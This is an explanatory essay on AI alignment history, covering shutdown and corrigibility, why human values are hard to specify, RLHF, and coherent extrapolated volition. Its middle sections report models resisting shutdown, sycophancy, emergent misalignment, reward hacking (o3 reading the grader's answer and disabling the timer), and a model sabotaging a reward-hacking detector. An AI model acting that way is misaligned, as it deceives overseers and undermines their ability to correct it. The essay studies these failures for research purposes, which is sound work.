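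A designer could try to prevent all this by making some of the robot's doubt permanent. But the robot would have to ignore evidence that ought to resolve that doubt, and it would keep consulting people about plainly harmless plans. The approach works best if the designers can write a learning rule that never needs outside correction, but designers who were sure they had done so would have much less need for the switch.

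### Formal work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what a corrigible AI should do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts the broad 2015 definition with a narrower one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which agents need only shut down when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper's own version forbids agents from trying to prevent shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, since people may want different behavior from a machine in the middle of surgery than from an idle one. It also lets agents encourage a request, because the old rule against causing the press would forbid an AI from telling people to switch it off before it causes a catastrophe.

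Some of the new results help explain the failures of 2015. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that have incomplete information, can switch off or rewire themselves, and maximize a single stream of reward in which later rewards count for less. It proves that no single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment such agents could face. A reward function might still work in a particular environment, but a designer could not count on it elsewhere.

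The proposed solution is to give the agent several separate rewards and rank them strictly, as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, with the second used only to break ties. Safety comes first, so the smallest loss of safety outweighs any gain on the task. This would stop the AI on the building site from giving up the button for a single point. But Soares and colleagues noted in a footnote a danger of strict rankings: an AI that must preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs" may spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

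*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) stays closer to the original problem and offers a method for turning a goal into one that accepts updates. The method is meant to satisfy four of the five conditions, and an extension is meant to satisfy the remaining condition, that any new agents must also be corrigible. Utility indifference failed that condition in the building site example.

*Corrigibility Transformation* also criticizes Thornley's own design, in which an agent compares only possible futures of the same length. It might prefer a productive ten-day run to an idle ten-day run, but it does not rank a ten-day run against a twenty-day run, so it won't give anything up to run longer. According to the paper, this can make the agent perform worse at its task. It can also make the agent treat a very small chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, which means the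 agent is not reliably corrigible.

All of these designs begin with a goal that somebody writes down. Developers of large neural networks don't write down goals this way, so they can't install a ranking or a compensation term and know that the network will follow it. Christiano has suggested, according to *The Veto Variable*, that developers could instead reward deference and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown, and that this training might settle on a system that stays corrigible. Whether it would stay corrigible in situations unlike its training is an open question that no theorem about the off-switch game resolves. Some trained models have resisted shutdown, the crudest form of correction, according to a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites.

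## Why human values are hard to specify

An off switch would matter much less if programmers could give an AI the right goal from the start, but the Singularity Institute expected most programmers to fail at this. Yudkowsky thought value specification, the problem of stating or conveying to a machine what humans value, was hard for three reasons that later readers often conflated. He thought human values are complex, so no short description covers them, and fragile, so a description with one part missing may lead to a worthless future. He also thought they are hard to convey, because a machine can know exactly what people value and still have no reason to act on it.

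These claims need separate evidence. For instance, values could be complex without being fragile if people would lose only the one value that was forgotten. A language model that answers moral questions well may be evidence against one claim but not against the others.

### Ten commandments and 245 drives

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky argued against giving an AI a few great moral principles. He pictured everything that moves a person as a sum:

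U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible future and each term is one human drive, such as the wish for safety or for liberty. Yudkowsky claimed only that there are hundreds of drives, so 245 is an example. Suppose a programmer's ten commandments give the AI rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI will then give no weight to U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. It might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands".

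A made-up calculation shows how much the omission can cost. Let the AI divide 245 units of resources among 245 equally important drives, each of which contributes the square root of what it receives. An equal division gives

245 × √1 = 245

An AI that counts only ten drives will divide everything among those ten:

10 × √24.5 ≈ 49.5

The ten drives included in the AI's measure of value do almost five times as well as before, but people lose four fifths of what they valued. The AI takes resources from the other 235 drives because using them for the ten scores higher on its measure, not because it is hostile to the rest.

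Yudkowsky conceded that human psychology isn't governed by utility functions. He also expected real proposals to do worse than his example, because they usually consist of ten moral statements without the emotions that lead people to read them sensibly. A human student who hears "do no harm" fills in the rest from feelings shared with the teacher, which a machine built from scratch lacks.

"Complex" here refers to algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, so a million zeros are simple and a million random digits are not. Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love and freedom. It argues that nobody could encode this list in one page of code, because the list has many items and few of them have a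 short definition that separates the valuable kind from the worthless kind. It grants that this cannot be established for certain without a theory of what moral statements mean.

According to *Complexity of value*, an AI trained to act well on problems A, B and C may act badly on an unfamiliar problem D, because goodness has no common core that applies to all of them. Finding the truth does seem to rely on a core set of abilities that work on very different problems, since people can understand general relativity with brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers.

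People can't easily write their values down either, as Muehlhauser and Helm argued from psychology and neuroeconomics. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), volunteers chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had "chosen" it.

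*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* points out that complex values don't always call for a complicated future. Someone might value a hundred things but spend nearly all of a vast fortune on one of them, because having more of the other ninety-nine stops mattering after a certain amount. A programmer would still need a full description of that person's values to find out which one it is.

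### The wish that blows up the building

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of the complexity of human values is a 2007 post, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. For example, if it resets 99% of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those with tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

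The device does not understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, but it avoids almost every future in which someone presses that button, and a burning beam kills you before you can.

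You might forbid explosions, but then she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. You wanted her alive, healthy, and preferably not terrified. You would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her, and you might hesitate if a convicted murderer would die instead. Each patch adds another of your judgments to the wish, and Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

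The explosion is not inevitable, though. Suppose that without the device a rescue has a 1 in 100 chance and a gas explosion has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the device favors it over a rescue by more than

0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000 to 1

With a weaker pump, a fireman would usually come to the rescue. The danger depends on both the wording of the wish and how hard the pump pushes toward extreme results. Yudkowsky allowed for this by exempting genies that are not very powerful or intelligent.

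### Fragility

Yudkowsky went further in January 2009, writing in *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He was happy to imagine a future that did not look human, such as a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he thought that only minds with values like ours would bring about even that future.

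Yudkowsky gave three examples of minds that each lack one human value. The first has no sense of boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. The second wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether this third mind was possible.

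These examples need a different arithmetic from the sum of 2004. Suppose a future has ten good qualities, each scored from 0 to 1, and nine are perfect while one is missing. If the scores add up, the future keeps nine tenths of its value:

(9 × 1) + 0 = 9 out of 10

If they multiply, it keeps nothing:

1⁹ × 0 = 0

For value to be fragile, at least some qualities must combine in a way closer to multiplication than addition, so that losing one destroys nearly all the value. Yudkowsky claimed that this is true of more than one quality, but not that it is true of all of them. Consciousness is a plausible example, since most of what people value seems to need someone to experience it. Boredom is a less clear case, because a mind without it might repeat one perfect experience forever, which might be a waste but still worth something.

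Readers of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper, argued about boredom. One pointed out that any efficient optimizer will look for something new while much remains unexplored. Another compared this to saying that an optimizer feels hunger if it has to eat to live. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that such a machine would explore only as much as was useful, then repeatedly use the best thing it had found.

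A more awkward objection is that people's values differ too. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, an all-powerful person should worry us nearly as much as an all-powerful machine. Defenders can reply that people differ mostly in how much weight they give to the same things, whereas a machine may not value some of those things at all. Fragility would then be a claim about missing values, and a machine that had all of them in slightly wrong proportions might be much less dangerous.

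### Hibbard's happy faces

A programmer who cannot write values down might let the machine learn them from people. The abstract of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends detailed learning of human values, followed by reflection on them. Hibbard's 2001 proposal also relied on learning: simple machines would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they learned into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it.

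In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that either a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003) quoted the exchange in his reply. By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy.

Hibbard (2006) answered by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognition system more accurate than a human, and that smiley faces would not fool it. In his public reply, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy would be unable to tell a drawing from a face.

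Yudkowsky (2006) thought an AI would not review its own program and hand it back on finding a mistake, because "The AI *is* the code." Even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the Army's tank photographs, would have sorted them by the weather, because nothing in the photographs indicated that the tanks were the difference that mattered. A machine trained to make people smile could likewise count smiley faces as smiles. While it is too weak to make smiley faces, nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it is strong, its makers' frowns matter little to it compared with the number of smiley faces it can produce.

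Yudkowsky gave the mathematical side in a 2008 post, *Magical Categories*. His example was a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, but a much smaller one shows the point. A three-by-three image has nine pixels, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" sorts each picture into yes or no, so there are 2⁵¹² possible concepts, a number with 155 digits. If a teacher labels 500 of the 512 pictures, the concepts that fit every label still number

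2¹² = 4,096

The labels don't determine which of these is right, so the learner needs a built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others, and this may not match the teacher's. Hibbard hadn't thought about molecular smiley faces when he formed his concept of a smile. He rejected them at once because he didn't want a galaxy full of them, and that judgment draws on values the machine hasn't learned.

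New cases can also raise moral questions. Yudkowsky gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought over her life support. An AI trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not infer the answer, since nobody then had faced the question. In his view, even a perfect concept of a human smile would fail as a goal, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

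Hibbard (2006) replied by asking for a scenario in which the machine recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning as people change. His 2004 version already worked this way. The people the machine recognized reinforced its idea of happiness by agreeing with it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then manufacture things that resembled people saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

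Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, but that ability doesn't determine which one it would value. Continual relearning helps more, because people could correct the machine when it met something new, as long as it had not yet gained control of them or of the signal they send. The counting argument is also weaker than it seems, because every learner faces an enormous number of possible concepts, and a child still learns the word "dog" from a few examples. We need experiments to find out whether a machine's tendencies resemble ours closely enough.

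### "Understanding is not caring"

In 2014, Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, attacked the whole family of scenarios as logically incoherent. His *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* takes its title from an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a drug drip while they protest. In the version IEET published, he also complained that such stories were doing enormous damage to the public's idea of AI.

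Loosemore argued that a machine able to overpower humanity must be very good at using context and at noticing when a conclusion contradicts everything else it knows. Such a machine would know what people mean by happiness, so it would put them on a dopamine drip to make them happy only if it treated its reasoning from the goal to the drip as beyond question. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought a machine built on it would probably detect the contradiction in its own design.

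Online critics replied that no one believed the doctrine. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore answered that Omohundro had agreed, in conversation at the workshop where Loosemore presented the paper, that it was implicit in the AIs under discussion. A critic in the same thread thought Loosemore had misnamed the problem. The critic argued that the AI could accept that any of its factual beliefs might be wrong, including its beliefs about what people meant. But if its goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a recorded sample as closely as possible, the protests only confirm its prediction that people would dislike the drip. They are not evidence that the drip fails to produce the right chemistry.

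People relate to evolution in a similar way. We know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet couples use contraception and feel no obligation to serve that function.

Loosemore's argument holds for a machine that aims at whatever its programmers meant, since such a machine would use its knowledge of their meaning to revise its plans. He thought this was the natural way to build a machine, with its goals made of the same concepts that it keeps improving as it learns. Yudkowsky had wanted much the same thing in 2001, when he designed an AI that treats its stated goals as guesses. But nobody knew how to give a machine that aim, and intelligence alone doesn't provide it.

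### Barnett and GPT-4

In 2023 the argument could be applied to a real machine. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave sensible answers to questions about mothers in burning buildings. That October, Matthew Barnett asked in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they once thought.

Barnett wrote about "value identification", the problem of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is. He distinguished this from understanding human values, because a machine that understands them may lie about them or stay silent. He cautioned that he was not accusing MIRI of thinking AIs would fail to understand human values. GPT-4 answers when people ask, and Barnett thought it judged outcomes nearly as well as an average person. He reasoned that if people can obtain such a function, an AI only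 needs to care about maximizing it, and the complexity of human values is no longer an obstacle in itself.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his post on wishes, objecting that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the Outcome Pump is not an AI and has no understanding. He said the post was about how much a superintelligence's goals must include, and that he had never claimed a superintelligence could not predict human judgments.

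The early texts give each of them some support. In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote that "The only safe genie is a genie that shares all your judgment criteria", and sharing criteria is more than knowing them. He made the same distinction in his 2006 emails to Hibbard. But in 2008 he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". He thought no training data could fully mark out those boundaries. GPT-4 learned a usable version of them from ordinary text, in which people had already argued about Schiavo and thousands of other hard cases. This went better than the 2008 post would have led readers to expect.

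Barnett therefore has a good case that one part of the problem has become easier. He did not claim that anyone had solved the rest, and his function may not survive being used as a goal. Suppose a model misjudges only one plan in a million, but rates each of those disasters above every good plan. Someone who asks about ten plans will almost certainly never see the error. A machine that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will come across about

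1,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1,000

disasters, and it will pick one of them. Yudkowsky added that the function has to exist somewhere physically, as a person with a button or a program on a computer, and a powerful optimizer can interfere with it there. That is wireheading again.

### How current models get their values

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a sermon or a fraudulent email equally well. Developers then train it toward the answers they want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the basis of the usual method:

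1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model typically turns a difference in scores into a probability:

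P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time.

Much like Hibbard's plan, this method trains one machine to recognize human approval and uses its judgments to reinforce another. It has made language models far more helpful and polite, but it has the weakness Yudkowsky described. In 2017 OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand, trained to grasp an object, had learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to grasp it. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, including clicks on a thumbs-up button.

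People noticed both failures and corrected them. A discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* raises the worry that they might not always be able to, because a system powerful enough to deceive its raters could earn more approval by deceiving them than by doing what they asked.

Anthropic also uses a written constitution to train its Claude models. In its original 2022 method, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers using written principles, and an AI then did much of the comparing of answers that people had done before. The 2023 constitution was mostly a list of separate principles, some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The constitution published in January 2026 is a long essay addressed to Claude, and the company also uses the essay to produce training material. It has a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons,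 but it mostly explains the reasons for its guidance and relies on Claude's judgment.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude resembles another set of commandments, but it avoids Yudkowsky's complaint in one respect, since Claude has already learned from a vast amount of human writing what words such as "harm" and "honesty" usually mean. The complexity is in the network's billions of numbers, and the constitution only has to refer to it. The constitution's emphasis on reasons is similar to the "shapers" of the 2001 book. Anthropic also asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other ethical judgments for now, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. Anthropic cannot tell from any of this how far a model has adopted what it has read.

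### Evidence from trained models

An experiment published in February 2025 showed that developers may know little about what they are teaching a model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained no discussion of morality. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

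In the control groups, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flaws alone were not enough to cause the change. The network seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would plant them secretly.

This result supports the claim that values are hard to convey, since nobody had tried to teach the model contempt for humanity. It is also evidence against a strong form of the claim that goodness has no core. If a network stored its values as hundreds of unrelated parts, training it to secretly write bad code shouldn't change its opinions about world government. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he would not have predicted the result, and that it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were becoming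 tangled together inside the network. If so, training a network in one good habit might encourage others.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore an affected model. But developers have to notice a problem before they can repair it, and eight well-chosen questions cover only a small part of what a model will face in use.

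Reward hacking occurs when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model did it in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one group of research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts at another, more varied group. When asked to make a program faster, o3 found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it, and disabled the clock. In August 2026, METR reported that agents that had attacked an outside company during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

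These models cheated even though they could state that users did not want them to. This is the gap between understanding and caring that Loosemore's critics described, though on a small scale and in machines that usually do as people ask. Of the two groups of tasks, cheating was common in the one where the model could see how its work would be scored, so better tests and closer supervision can remove some of it.

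Anthropic researchers found a connection between reward hacking and emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

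The most effective remedy the researchers tried was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The model received the same rewards for the same actions, so what it learned from them depended on how the cheating had been described to it.

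## Coherent extrapolated volition: letting humanity's idealized wishes set the goal

If nobody can write down everything people value, an AI might instead infer its goal from people themselves. It can't simply do what they ask, because people often misjudge how to get what they want. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI does what humanity would decide if people knew more, thought better and had matured further together.

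### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky began with the example of a man named Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred thinks it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Box A is Fred's decision, but box B is what Yudkowsky called his "volition", because Fred would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

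Bigger questions need more extrapolation. Fred belongs to an imaginary people of hunter-gatherers who have never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and different educations might lead him to write quite different programs. Today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of these later versions. Some of his present wishes already apply, though. Even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

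Nobody can read a volition directly from a brain, so programmers have to define a procedure for predicting it, which Yudkowsky called a "dynamic". Three things make its predictions less reliable:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred may not want the banana if he gets it, and complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

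Yudkowsky thought that people dealing with one another should not extrapolate far beyond each other's present wishes, because they predict badly and like to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Under this rule, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision. Yudkowsky did not apply the rule to a superintelligence. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him.

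### The eight clauses

The essay defines CEV in one long sentence, which Yudkowsky called poetic and then explained clause by clause:

- "Knew more": Fred would ask for box B.
- "Thought faster": someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would prefer a simple method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
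- "Had grown up farther together": the AI predicts how people would influence one another, not what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- "Converges rather than diverges": if the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the AI leaves them open.
- "Cohere rather than interfere": the AI acts on wishes that support one another.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": Fred's volition includes only those desires that he would want it to include.
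- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

Much of the moral improvement comes from the clause about the people we wish we were, but that clause removes Fred's hatred only because Fred disapproves of it. A man who has thought about his hatred and is proud of it would keep it, unless more knowledge or other people's company changed his mind.

Coherence is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gave no formula, but suppose a group's weight is its size times the strength of its wish times a score for clarity from 0 to 1. If the large group scores 2 for strength and 0.5 for clarity, and the small group scores 8 and 1, their weights are

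0.60 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6

0.10 × 8 × 1 = 0.8

The small group wins, but this calculation needs a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, and nobody has one. Baum (2020) adds in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that some people refuse to trade away certain values for anything. One person may think that nobody should ever be free to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. An AI that measured the strength of both views might find that they are infinitely strong and opposed.

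The AI should also listen more readily to "don't do that" than to "do this". Yudkowsky imagined that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In made-up numbers, suppose each step of distance halves the force of a "do" and takes a tenth off the force of a "don't". After three steps, they keep

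0.5³ = 12.5%

0.9³ = 73%

Which rule applies depends on how much of the future a wish rules out, not on its wording, since anyone can rephrase "do this" as "don't do anything else". A wish to protect cheesecakes leaves almost every possible future open, while a wish to fill everyone's life with them leaves very few.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky meant CEV to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would work out what humanity wants and carry it out, rather than run the world forever. People might want a legislature, a constitution, or a better way of extrapolating their wishes. They might also want no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down. The programmers would therefore not have to get everything right, but their version would have to work well enough to find out what people want. This extends the 2001 plan for an AI that repairs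 its own design, but relies on humanity's judgment instead of the programmers'.

He also described what life under CEV might be like. CEV would set a few background rules that work like laws of nature and are simple enough for everyone to learn, but it would not manage the details of people's lives. Within two days of writing the essay, he realized that he had confused this description of a good future with the design of a starting procedure, but he left the mistake in and added a note.

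The confusion affected his rules about coherence and influence. In a good place to live, people should probably have to compromise before they impose new rules on one another. But if the starting procedure requires compromise on everything, including whether to drop that requirement, people may never escape the programmers' first attempt. Yudkowsky therefore moved these rules out of the core of the design and suggested that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the procedure completely. This makes the example of the 60% and the 10% less reassuring, because a strong minority is safe only if no such majority changes how the AI counts.

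In a June 2004 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky also made the correction that CEV depends on what extrapolated humanity would decide, rather than what it would want. An AI with the fixed goal of satisfying people's wishes might rewire the people, as the AI in one of the 2001 dialogues planned to do. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's, so it would alter people only if extrapolated humanity would decide to. He was not sure how to define this formally.

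### Failing safely and the Last Judge

Humanity's wishes may turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, in which case Yudkowsky required the attempt to "fail visibly and safely." A young AI that meets too much spread and muddle should leave the question open, call a programmer, or shut down rather than guess.

Even if the procedure produces an answer, that answer may be badly wrong. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He did not find this an easy choice, because even a good future would contain something that horrified us. An honest judge from 1800 might have rejected the year 2000 because, Yudkowsky wrote, even most American abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

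He allowed the programmers to stop the process but not to adjust it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But anyone who can say no repeatedly can steer. Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three tries, which he counted as a small influence over the future:

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

Repeated tries also make the check less reliable. Suppose the judge catches nine out of ten faulty designs. The chance that at least one of three faulty designs gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With twelve designs it is

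1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, describes this as a conflict between debugging and temptation. Ancient Greeks who looked at the result might reject it because it contained too few glorious deaths in battle. If they refused on principle to look, a programming error might turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that the programmers learn only that the judge rejected the future.

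### Advice for al-Qaeda

People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would most likely destroy the world by accident, as anyone else would. But he also used the question to argue that CEV is fair. Suppose the terrorists are skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and cautious enough to fear ruining the future by their own standards. What should someone who hates their values advise them to do?

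It would be useless to tell al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence to give up Islam. Yudkowsky instead imagined them discussing what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was building one. One programmer suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. Another replies that the American would never take that advice. They need advice that he could accept and that would protect him even from mistakes he can't see. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate a wiser one, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky would give the programmers the same advice, so he concluded that he should follow it himself.

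Yudkowsky's other example is Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky would ignore any advice that depends on the adviser's own name. Dennis would then have to recommend a general policy, and few policies he would accept from others would give him the world.

This argument gives programmers a useful test: anyone who plans to build in their own moral code should ask whether they would want their worst enemy to do the same. But it works only on people who already suspect that they may be wrong. A believer who is certain that God has revealed the truth may see no reason to treat the atheist's position as equal to his own. Yudkowsky replied that if a scripture really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would recognize this. But the believer may think that faith comes from obedience or grace, that thinking faster will only lead people away from it, and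 that the procedure therefore already favors the atheist.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes the story for ending with the atheist and the fundamentalists discovering that they share one extrapolated volition. It argues that people have no such hidden common goal, only "our own culture's thick and particularistic morality". The criticism overstates what the essay claims, since the two sides agree on a procedure and each still hopes it will prove them right. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether careful projects would have anything left to fight over.

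Arbital defends such agreements by comparing them to science. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million can still agree to let experiments settle it. But they expect one answer that holds for both of them. Two people with different values may have good reason to expect that their extrapolated selves will still disagree, and the one who expects to lose has less reason to agree to the arrangement.

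The argument also leaves open whose wishes should count, and how much. A commenter on Arbital's page points out that people would prefer different rules. Some would want equal weight for everyone alive, others weight in proportion to present influence, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight for future generations. The commenter thought equal weight was an odd way to avoid a conflict, since it would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

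### Philosophers' ideal advisors

Moral philosophers have proposed similar ideas for well over a century. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's future good is what they would desire now if they foresaw the results of every choice open to them. But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. For example, someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but their fully informed self would already know. In 1986 Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Philosophers call such accounts ideal-advisor theories.

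Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a similar account of reasons for action. Smith held that when we say someone has a reason to do something, we assume that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about it. CEV needs less agreement. Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, says "coherent" means only that the AI should act on whichever parts of people's extrapolated wishes cohere, not that those wishes will cohere.

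CEV also resembles John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended ideal-preference theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. According to Baum, they hoped idealizing preferences might remove the contradictions in what each person wants now.

Yudkowsky explained why he liked these theories in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong article. Telling a chess programmer that the program should make "good moves" doesn't tell them what to write. A test for whether a position is won gives the program something to search for. He thought that adding true information to a model of a person's decisions and running the model for longer was closer to such a test than telling an AI to do what is right.

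A co-author of the article, who writes as crazy88, applied to CEV four objections that the philosopher David Sobel had raised against ideal advisors in 1994:

- A person changes over time, so the ideal versions of that person at twenty and at sixty may give conflicting advice.
- We may have to live some lives in order to judge them, and living one may bias us about the others. The advisor would have to live each life, forget it, and finally recover all the memories together. Remembering a life in this way may be very unlike living it.
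- Recovering the memories of so many lives might drive the advisor insane.
- An advisor used to perfection might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

The article suggests a "parliament" of versions of the same person, who vote and trade with one another. This combines the conflicting voices without requiring any member to live several lives and forget them. But no member can compare all the possible lives, and if most of those lives would drive the person mad, a randomly selected parliament could be mad too.

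Yudkowsky doubted that an advisor needs to live a life to judge it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin a great idea, but he didn't want his advisor to give him heroin for that reason. He also traced the advice to die to loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An advisor with this bias would see ordinary life as an enormous loss compared with its own position, while one that compared outcomes directly would see how much an ordinary person would enjoy an improvement. Another commenter thought the obvious advice would be to raise the person to the advisor's level.

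The article generally defends CEV as a way for an AI to find out what people value. Ideal-advisor theories define what is good for someone, so a single absurd result can refute them, but a method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough. This defense is harder for Yudkowsky to use, because Arbital also defines "right" in terms of extrapolated volition. If that definition is correct, there is no separate standard for judging whether CEV is accurate enough, and Sobel's objections apply in full. CEV would also have to be very accurate, because it would govern everyone's future.

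### Whether people would agree

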